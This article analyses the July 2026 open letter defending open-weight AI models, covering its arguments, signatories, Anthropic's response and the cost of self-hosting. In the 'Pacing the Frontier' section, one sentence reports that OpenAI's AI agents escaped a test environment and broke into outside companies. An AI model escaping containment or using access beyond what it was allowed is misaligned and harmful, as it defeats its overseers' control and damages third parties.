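# The 2026 open letter asking Washington for a free and competitive AI market

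## What the companies asked for and when

On 24 July 2026 a group of 25 technology companies, investors and industry bodies, led by Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, published a three-page open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asked US policymakers not to restrict AI models that anyone can download, and to help with computing power and shared data. Officials in the Trump administration were weighing limits on Chinese AI models at the time. On 4 August the conservative news site Townhall, which introduced the phrase "free market", presented the letter as a call for a free and competitive AI market. That description fits the request not to restrict models but not the requests for help.

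### Weights, open and closed

The AI models in dispute consist mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives useful output, and they then determine how it responds. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture (its fixed plan of calculations) to produce an output from a given input. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

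The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, usually for a fee, and the developer can change it, refuse a customer or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can copy the model, run it on machines they choose, and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, puts open-weight models at more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) in 2025.

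Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the events of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends in *Kimi K3* (2026) running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Few organisations own that much hardware, so most users of such a large model will go on renting it from a hosting company. Because the weights are published, they can choose the host or switch to another.

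Journalists and officials often call such models "open source", a term that implies more than open weights provide. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, gives the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans programmed the kernel, and developers can read and alter its code and reliably rebuild the working program from it. A model's weights come from training, and reading them does not explain why the model behaves as it does. For open-source AI, the Initiative therefore requires a developer to publish not only the weights but also the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

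An open-weight release may meet only the weights requirement of the Initiative's definition. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked components or came with incompatible legal terms. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the letter of 24 July. The signatories call the models they are defending "open-weight" or "open" throughout, never "open source".

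Despite this gap, someone with only the weights can adapt a model quite thoroughly, though they mostly cannot find out how it came to be the way it is or build it again. The Initiative itself rejects the idea that training data is to a model what source code is to a program, because people who modify a finished model do not necessarily need the original data.

### From Kimi K3 to the letter

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said K3 came close to the leading closed models, according to Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026). Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the launch rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

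At that point only Moonshot's partners could download the model. Moonshot offered K3 to everyone else through its own apps and programming interface, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown in the last hours before that date, and Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, records the release on the 27th. So when the companies published their letter defending open-weight releases, the most talked-about open-weight model of the summer was still available to the public only as a hosted service.

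American companies had some reason to think the government would act abruptly. About a month before K3, export controls (rules requiring a licence to send certain technology to foreign places or people) took an American developer's models offline for almost three weeks, disrupting the organisations that relied on them. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* recounts the episode and says some observers considered it an overreaction.

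On Monday 20 July, Axios published *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). According to its unnamed sources, parts of the administration had tried in 2025 to introduce measures that would have effectively banned foreign open models, but officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped them. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 had revived the idea. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios, so that week the companies had a press report but no draft rule to answer clause by clause. This may partly explain why the letter is general.

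The same report quoted a post from the previous day by David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House. Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, said they had "laid their cards on the table", and called on the rest of Silicon Valley to do the same. The letter appeared five days after the post. It reads like the kind of response Sacks was inviting, but the timing does not prove that anyone wrote it for that reason.

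Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on Friday 24 July in his first post on X, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella shared it too. The developer and blogger Simon Willison described it as "shepherded by Microsoft" in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). He thought it was meant to discourage the government from banning or limiting open-weight models on safety grounds.

On Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Nvidia and more than 25 other companies launched an Open Secure AI Alliance to press for open research and regulatory support, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories. The Townhall article followed on 4 August. On 5 August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described a new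 White House framework under which companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, which states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. What to do about Chinese models remained unsettled.

### The argument, paragraph by paragraph

The signatories begin by saying that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged a prevailing belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Software from that movement now underlies most of the internet, as well as systems at the largest technology companies, in the US military and in federal agencies. The signatories write that the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI.

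This is a fair summary of the history, but it supports less than the companies need. The benefits of open-source software came partly from developers reading one another's code, and people cannot read model weights in that way. In the letter's account, the pioneers were also up against a business orthodoxy, not a government trying to stop them. The story shows that openly developed technology can flourish alongside proprietary technology, which is relevant to whether open models are worth having. It offers little evidence on what happens when a government restricts release, or on whether some releases are dangerous enough to justify restriction.

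In the next paragraph, the companies argue that American leadership depends on whether AI spreads into every sector, and that a single frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) cannot decide it. Cheap and adaptable models count for more by this standard than they would if leadership depended on having the best model. If it did, the closed American labs would be the country's main asset, and K3 would be a reason to protect them. The companies say that spread requires wider access, competition, strong "application layers" (the products that other firms build on top of models) and more control for Americans over the technology they use. They call open-weight models "an important part" of the foundation but do not claim that these models are enough by themselves.

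On access, the companies argue that startups, established firms, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. An organisation can keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems and run smaller, specialised ones for the rest. The companies think matching the model to the job will keep AI affordable as its use grows to billions of everyday tasks. They implicitly assume that closed frontier models will still be available to buy. Huang said openly in the post accompanying the letter that the world needs both open and closed frontier models, as quoted in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

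In a separate paragraph on competition, the companies argue that once many organisations can adapt and deploy the same advanced model, competition spreads from model developers to the suppliers of cloud computing, chips, applications and services, which lowers costs and spreads the gains. This is easy to follow for cloud companies, since two that offer identical weights have to compete on price, speed or service. It is harder to see how open weights increase competition among developers, because a developer has to pay to train the next model before giving it away, and the companies don't explain in the letter how it would recover that cost.

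The paragraph on customer control is about lock-in, a customer's inability to change supplier without great expense or loss. A business that builds its procedures around a closed model may lose what it has built if the supplier raises prices or retires the model. With open weights, the companies argue, the business can keep control of its data, adapt the model, move it elsewhere, and own the improvements. The paragraph first presents the benefit as a firm's control over its own systems, then as "American sovereignty and prosperity", but the first doesn't guarantee the second. An American hospital running Kimi K3 on its own servers would have all the control the paragraph describes and still depend on a Chinese developer for the next version.

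The companies then concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". After release, the original developer no longer controls the weights, and others can modify them in ways that are difficult to trace or reverse. Critics of open release raise the same concerns. The companies argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

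The companies then go beyond this defence and claim that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that safety "may depend" on more people being able to test models. This wording is more careful than some of the coverage suggested. They argue that outsiders cannot always see when a closed model fails, that intruders can breach one, and that if society depends on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open-weight models let a large community examine behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards against harmful use.

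The companies' argument against banning open weights does not address the options between prohibition and free release, such as a government requiring testing before release or delaying a particular model. Nor do the companies reconcile the risk they admit with their proposal, made within two paragraphs of that admission, to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is workable for a closed model, because the developer can fix or withdraw the model once someone demonstrates the harm, but by then no one can recall an open-weight model.

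### What they wanted from policymakers

The requests themselves take up two short paragraphs near the end. In the letter's own words, the companies want policymakers to act by:

- "expanding access to compute for startups and researchers", compute being the processing power needed to train and run models;
- "investing in shared training assets (datasets, tools, evaluation frameworks)";
- "avoiding premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas";
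- answering misuse of distillation with "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" in place of "sweeping restrictions".

A further sentence, about how application layers can expand "sovereign use of AI", is too vague to count as a separate request.

The companies ask for public support in the form of compute and shared training assets, but they attach no sum to these requests and name no agency or programme. As AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* pointed out, the letter came with no specific legislative or regulatory proposal. A government that followed the letter's advice would go well beyond leaving the market alone, because it would be paying for or arranging inputs to AI development and deciding who qualified for them.

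The request about restrictions depends on the word "premature", which the companies do not define. The word implies that some restrictions might be justified later, and the closest the letter comes to a test for when is its earlier phrase about demonstrated harms. The companies also do not say whose models they mean. The request could cover a measure aimed only at Chinese models, since such a measure would restrict open models and might well reduce competition in the United States. But an official could also endorse every sentence of the letter and support American open-weight models while restricting Chinese ones. The ambiguity about Chinese models matters because the letter was published four days after reports of exactly such restrictions, though it may also have made the letter easier to sign.

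The companies are more specific about distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train or improve another. They describe it as a widely used technique for improving, evaluating and validating models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they accept as a legitimate concern. As Lichtenberg notes, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model in building K3. The letter gives no test for telling the lawful practice from the unlawful one, though Moonshot's case would depend on that distinction.

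The closing paragraph adds no request. It restates the hoped-for benefits and says the United States should lead in building an open AI economy.

### The letter and its coverage

The letter does not contain the word "China", as Shepard noted the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* added that the text does not directly mention the Chinese open-model developers Moonshot and DeepSeek either. The companies' closest reference is their warning about driving innovation "overseas".

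The letter does not name China, but reporters did. The South China Morning Post ran Chow (2026), *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, under a subheading in which the companies urge policymakers not to drive more users to Chinese AI systems. Fox Business wrote of a "global AI race" in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. These are plausible interpretations of the companies' motives, given the date, but they are only interpretations. Lichtenberg suggested that China was an awkward subject for the signatories because, a week before the letter, President Xi Jinping had told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose stretching the concept of national security too far in AI, and had presented China as the champion of openness.

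The Townhall article goes furthest beyond the letter. Bolt (2026), in *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington DC*, quotes the letter accurately and at some length, and is right that the companies warn against leaving AI to a few providers. But Bolt also says they warn about losing ground to "Chinese rivals", and credits them with restating the truth that "free market competition" is the surest way to lower costs and spread prosperity. The word "market" does not appear in the letter. Bolt also discusses the letter alongside disputes over federal equity stakes in AI firms, data-centre regulation and new taxes, none of which the companies mention.

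Bolt and Lichtenberg also changed the letter's passage about the 1980s. In the letter, it was software companies that wanted to keep software closed. Bolt turns that belief in corporate control of code into an "instinct to regulate" that has now returned. Lichtenberg similarly writes that the companies warned Washington against over-restricting AI in the way some had feared would happen to open-source software.

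## Who signed, who did not, and what each stands to gain

The version of the letter that Nvidia published on 24 July had 25 signatories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three American companies best known for closed frontier models, were not among them. Two of them had signed within three days, which complicates the common view that each company simply backed whatever would make it money.

### From 25 names to more than 270

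OpenAI signed before Google and SpaceX. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) puts the count at 50 about a day after the letter's publication, with OpenAI by then on the list. Google had not signed when TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) appeared, but both Google and SpaceX had signed by the end of the weekend of 25–26 July, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026). SpaceX's signature was unsurprising because its chief executive, Elon Musk, had declared "full support" on X on launch day, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported.

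Amazon joined on Monday 27 July. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, wrote that the company supported the letter's broad direction but that parts needed further definition. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 77 names around then, though it wrongly dated all of them to 24 July. Willison reported 235 on 2 August, and a day later the list gathered by Nvidia and Microsoft had 273 names.

In late November 2026, the list of signatories on Microsoft's page still did not include Anthropic or Apple. Anthropic's absence drew nearly all the attention. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had attacked the closed labs before the letter came out, wrote that "the entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" now favoured open-source AI, overlooking Apple. Not signing is weak evidence of opposition. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI executives, is not on the list either,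 yet Axios names it as a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched to defend open models.

Some of the 273 signatories are connected, so the letter represents fewer than 273 separate opinions. Wang Zhiyuan pointed out one connection on the first day, in Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator set up the American Innovators Network, a Washington lobby group, in April 2025. All three were among the original 25 signatories, and they represent much the same interest. The longer list also includes GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, as well as Red Hat and its owner, IBM.

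Wang also points out that Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz issued a joint policy statement in October 2024 asking regulators to protect open-source AI, so at least these two signatories did not adopt their position in response to Kimi K3.

### What the signatories sell

Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the model developers among them (Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection) all published weights already. The first claim is slightly overstated, because Microsoft resells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service. Still, hardly any of the original signatories had much to lose from open weights, though the full list is more mixed.

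| Main business | Examples from the list | What open weights mean for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell Technologies | More organisations buy hardware to run models themselves |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | They can rent out computing for models they did not pay to develop |
| Hosting of open models | Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Without open models they have little to host |
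| Applications | Replit, Perplexity, Notion, ServiceNow | Models cost less and suppliers are easier to change |
| Venture capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst | The startups they have invested in spend less on AI |
| Open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | A restriction could stop their own releases |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Open rivals take customers and push prices down |

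Several companies belong in more than one row. Google sells cloud computing and closed models, publishes some open models and designs its own AI chips. A few signatories, such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI, are nonprofits that fit none of the rows. The Linux Foundation, though, maintains the licence Nvidia used to release its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra in June.

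The application companies have the most obvious interest, and some are open about it. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini for *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone buying AI would welcome. Three weeks before the letter, Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models and that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek's. Both companies signed the letter. Nearly 200 startups had already sent the White House their own letter on 23 July. Wang reports that one participant warned that many American startups might not survive losing Chinese open models, because they would have to move their spending to closed suppliers such as Anthropic.

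Amazon has invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, and its Bedrock service sells access to both Anthropic's Claude models and open-weight models. State of AI argues that Amazon signed because anything that narrows Bedrock's catalogue is bad for Bedrock. That seems right, and it would apply to any cloud company whose customers want a choice of models.

OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain. On 22 July, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two labs as both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models. The next day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though he stopped short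 of opposing a ban. Signing the letter was therefore less of a reversal than it looked, and OpenAI had an open model of its own to protect.

Forlini suggests a further motive. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, a few weeks after the administration in effect forced two Anthropic models off the market. After that experience, OpenAI might fear cheap competitors less than a government that decides which models companies can offer.

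### Why a chip company wants cheap models

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights, for example, raise demand for hotels. An AI model is a complement of the chips and cloud computing that run it.

Suppose a company uses a closed model for a million tasks a month at one cent per task, for a bill of $10,000. Of that, $4,000 pays for computing and $6,000 goes to the model's developer for training costs and some profit. Then an equally good open-weight model appears. No developer collects a fee for it, so a hosting provider can charge half a cent per task, of which 0.4 cents pays for the same computing as before and the provider keeps 0.1 cents. At the lower price, the company finds more uses for AI and buys 2.5 million tasks a month.

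| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Price per task | 1 cent | 0.5 cents |
| Total bill | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| Paid for chips and cloud computing | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Kept by the hosting company | none | $2,500 |
| Kept by the model's developer | $6,000 | none |

Computing suppliers earn two and a half times as much without raising their prices, and the developer loses everything it was earning. The customer spends more in total but pays half as much per task.

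This result depends on the customer buying more. If the company needed only a million tasks, it would save $5,000 and the chip maker would gain nothing. The result also depends on how much computing the open model needs. If a smaller model did each task with half the computing, the number of tasks would have to more than double before the suppliers of computing gained. The letter's advice to use smaller models wherever they suffice may therefore not help chip sales unless use grows as much as the signatories expect.

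Nvidia has a more specific reason to like open models. Its largest customers are trying to depend on it less. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking to do the same. Companies that download a model's weights run them on their own machines or rent from smaller clouds, and Tom's Hardware points out that these buyers have no in-house chip to use instead of Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January that open models already produced one in every four tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate.

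Nvidia would still not want open models to ruin the closed labs, which buy huge numbers of its chips. It has also invested its profits in cloud providers and the biggest labs, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Huang says the world needs both closed and open frontier models, which fits Nvidia's interest in selling to the developers of both.

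Huang did more than anyone to make the letter famous. PPC Land recorded 63.2 million views for the post on X that launched it. Two days before the post, Huang had told Axios that American firms should be free to use Chinese models. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

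### Anthropic's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, titled *Our position on open-weights models*. Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei objects to a ban because it would address neither of the dangers that worry Anthropic most. The first is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain military superiority or repress its own people. Stopping American businesses from downloading Chinese models would not prevent this, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and never releases. The second is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself behaves in ways its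 developers did not intend. Amodei thinks open weights may add to this danger, but people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so a rule binding those businesses would not stop them.

Amodei asked for three other things:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, so Amodei expects that without American ones it cannot build more powerful models than the United States.
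- Washington should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei added that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

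Anthropic and the signatories agree on more than the coverage implied. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He also endorsed the letter's remedy for unlawful distillation, "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", saying Anthropic was asking for the same thing. They disagree about security. Amodei rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biological weapons as a case where it may help attackers more.

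Of the three requests, only mandatory testing is an alternative to what the signatories propose. Amodei wants to find out about a model's harms before anyone can download it, while the signatories want protections tied to harms that have already occurred.

### Is Anthropic protecting its business?

Sacks had accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The charge has some merit because Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed models, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and loses the $6,000 in the example above. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this "has never been my goal".

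Outsiders cannot check the intentions described in that reply, so it is more useful to consider how the three requests would affect Anthropic if Washington granted them. Tighter chip controls would slow the Chinese developers that undercut its prices. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic directly, since the White House had just accused Moonshot of building K3 with the outputs of an Anthropic model. Testing would burden every developer, including Anthropic, but rich companies can absorb the cost more easily. Critics of safety rules call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules intended to restrain large firms end up protecting them. The exemption for less capable models partly addresses that concern, but it does not help a small company whose model is capable enough to require testing.

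However, none of the three requests would stop an American business from using K3, whose weights came out on the day of Amodei's statement. K3 was the immediate commercial threat, and a ban would have dealt with it. Amodei dismissed a ban, the most effective protection available, which suggests that protecting sales was not the only aim, although several days of public criticism had by then made a ban awkward for any company to support.

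Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, made a different criticism. Palantir was one of the original 25 signatories, and Karp had been attacking the closed labs since at least the start of July. Hours before Amodei's statement appeared, Karp told Fox Business that "if you want to win, you have to compete on the battlefield". He added that it would be "complete insanity" to restrict products for American companies while foreign ones could keep using them, because nobody could then claim that America had the best products in the world. Fox Business' *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* also quotes him as saying he is "not anti-Anthropic".

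Karp makes a good argument against banning Chinese models, but Amodei turned out to oppose a ban too. Karp's argument is much less relevant to testing, particularly testing that would apply to every country's models.

Karp also stands to gain if businesses question what they pay the AI labs for, because Palantir competes with the labs for the same corporate budgets. In the same interview, he promoted a platform that Palantir was building with Nvidia for the US government, using American open-weight models. Kahn (2026) had argued three weeks earlier, in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, that Karp was exaggerating the danger to other companies but that Palantir itself did have something to lose. By August, according to NDTV, Karp was asking why businesses should pay for AI that was not useful and that they did not control.

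### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, the day after Anthropic's statement, employees of the leading AI companies published a separate appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers worry that AI systems may soon do most AI research, which could speed up progress beyond what people can manage, and that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now.

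The employees' statement had 1,324 signers by 2 August, according to Willison, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also signed, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). All of these employers except Anthropic had signed the open-weights letter, but an employee's signature on the statement does not commit the employer. OpenAI, however, backed both appeals as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it and Anthropic as endorsers of the employees' statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects his remark to an incident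 that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies.

The two requests are compatible in principle, because one concerns who may hold a model's weights and the other how fast the most advanced research should go. A lab could slow its research and still publish the weights of last year's model.

They would be harder to reconcile if governments ever used the tools. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how much AI research their labs hand over to AI systems. A closed lab could apply the limit on its own servers, where inspectors could check it. If an open-weight model were capable enough to do the same research, anyone with a copy and sufficient hardware could continue that research outside the agreement, and the developer could not recall the copies. Negotiators might then want to delay the release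 of such models, and the signatories of the open-weights letter could well see that as a premature restriction. If the letter achieved its aim of "keeping the frontier plural", an agreement would also have to bind more parties.

Hardware may offer a way round this. K3 already needs 64 or more specialised chips, and large-scale automated research would presumably need many times that. Governments could try to monitor large concentrations of chips without restricting the weights. "Pacing the Frontier" asks Washington to help answer questions like whether they could do so reliably. A company can therefore support both appeals without contradiction, provided it accepts that the answer may turn out badly for open weights.

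### What a motive proves

After talking to several of the companies, Forlini was "not buying what any of these guys are saying". Forlini thought some of the concern was probably genuine, but everyone who had spoken against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. That interest is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not make the letter's claims false. Open models could cut a hospital's costs even if Nvidia profits from them, and prices would show whether they do.

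A company's motive to sign reduces the value of its signature as evidence. A signature supports a claim only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to sign if the claim were false. To use invented figures, suppose Nvidia had a 95% chance of signing if open weights were good for the country and a 90% chance if they were not. Its signature would multiply the odds that they are good by 95/90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. The signature of a company with chances of 40% and 10% would multiply the odds by four. The number of signatures therefore matters much less than which companies would have signed regardless, and the signatures of OpenAI and Google should count for more than those of chip makers and hosting companies.

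The two companies' signatures should not count for much more. Both signed after the letter had become popular, when not signing would have hurt them, and both publish some open models. By the same reasoning, Amodei's rejection of a ban deserves some weight because Anthropic stood to gain from one, though he was also under public pressure.

Guesses about motives can also be wrong. On the night of the launch, Wang wrote in Huxiu that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not possibly sign because every argument in the letter threatened their livelihood. Two of them signed within days. Commentators soon offered commercial explanations for that too, but appeals to self-interest don't explain much if they fit signing and not signing equally well.

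Knowing the signatories' motives helps a reader notice what the letter leaves out. Many of them sell the computing power that they want the government to make more widely available. They do not discuss testing before release, which would delay the models that many of them host, run or build on. Anthropic's statement also has a gap, since Amodei does not consider how mandatory testing might affect a small developer with a very capable model.

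## How downloadable models change the cost of using AI

According to the letter Nvidia published, open weights let every organisation "match the right model to the right job at the right cost". Closed developers also sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so organisations can do some of this matching without open weights. The claim therefore depends on how much cheaper open models are than closed models that could do the same work.

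### Three ways to pay for a model

AI companies usually charge by the token (a small piece of text). They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a customer sends. A closed developer's price covers training costs and profit as well as computing.

Customers can pay a hosting company such as Together AI by the token to use an open-weight model, instead of running it themselves. Nagle and Yue explain in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that hosts of the same model compete mainly on price and speed, and put much of their engineering work into running it more efficiently than a customer could.

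Customers can also download the weights and run the model themselves, which is called self-hosting. They then pay no per-token fees, but they do pay for chips, electricity and staff, even when the model is idle.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lists what several developers charged in September 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Z.ai is a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. The last column assumes three input tokens for every output token, the ratio Zhu (2026) uses in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices.

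| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | $0.25 | $1.50 | $0.56 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.24 |

Z.ai charges about half as much for its larger model as OpenAI does for Sol, and less than half as much for its small model as Google does for Flash-Lite. But the widest gap in the table is between large and small models. A customer saves 94% by moving a task from Opus 5 to Flash-Lite, and neither is an open model.

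### When self-hosting pays for itself

Self-hosting replaces a bill that grows with use by one that is mostly fixed. The two are equal when

monthly tokens = fixed monthly cost / (hosted price per token − own running cost per token)

Suppose a company would spend $20,000 a month on hardware and staff to run a model itself, plus $1 per million tokens on electricity and other running costs, while a host charges $5 per million. The company would save $4 on each million tokens it processes itself, so it would need to process 5 billion tokens a month to recover the $20,000. At 2 billion tokens, the host would charge $10,000 and self-hosting would cost $22,000. At 10 billion, the host would charge $50,000 and self-hosting would cost $30,000.

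At the break-even point, the hosted bill would be $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) found that American firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026. At that rate, a firm would need about 145 employees to spend $300,000, even if it spent its whole AI budget on this one model.

Current prices make self-hosting harder to justify. At the $2.15 that Z.ai charges for GLM 5.3, the break-even point rises to about 17 billion tokens a month if the company's own costs stay the same. At the 24 cents that Z.ai charges for GLM 5.3 Flash, the company would lose money at any volume, because its own running cost is $1.

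Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They estimated how much text nine open models could produce during business hours, what closed developers would charge for the same amount, and how long the savings would take to cover the cost of the hardware. A $2,000 graphics card running a small model would pay for itself within about three months. Kimi K2, an earlier and smaller model than K3, needed $240,000 of chips, which would take between 9 and 69 months to pay for themselves, depending on which closed model it replaced.

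These results depend heavily on what the small open models are compared with. Pan and colleagues compared them with leading closed models such as GPT-5, but a company content with a small open model could rent one instead of running its own. Qwen3-30B, one of the small models in the study, could produce 114 million tokens a month. At Z.ai's 2026 price for GLM 5.3 Flash, and with the mix of input and output in the study's formula, that many tokens would cost about $44 a month. After electricity costs, the savings would take almost six years to cover the price of the graphics card.

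Closed models have also become cheaper since the study. Kimi K2 took 9 months to pay for itself against Claude Opus 4, which cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At the September 2026 price of Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 26 months. Pan and colleagues assumed the machines would be fully busy throughout working hours, and left staffing costs for future research. An engineer who cost $15,000 a month would use three-quarters of the fixed budget in the example above.

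Running the largest open models in-house is even less affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. At $15,000 each, the price Pan and colleagues used for an older Nvidia chip, these would cost $960,000, or about $27,000 a month over three years. For most organisations, the savings from open weights therefore come from competition among hosts. Hospitals and banks may still have good reasons to run a model themselves, such as keeping patient or customer data on their own machines, but this will often cost them more.

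### Sending each task to a suitable model

Matching models to jobs at scale usually requires routing software, which sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the savings depend on the difference in price between the models and the share of the work that needs the expensive one.

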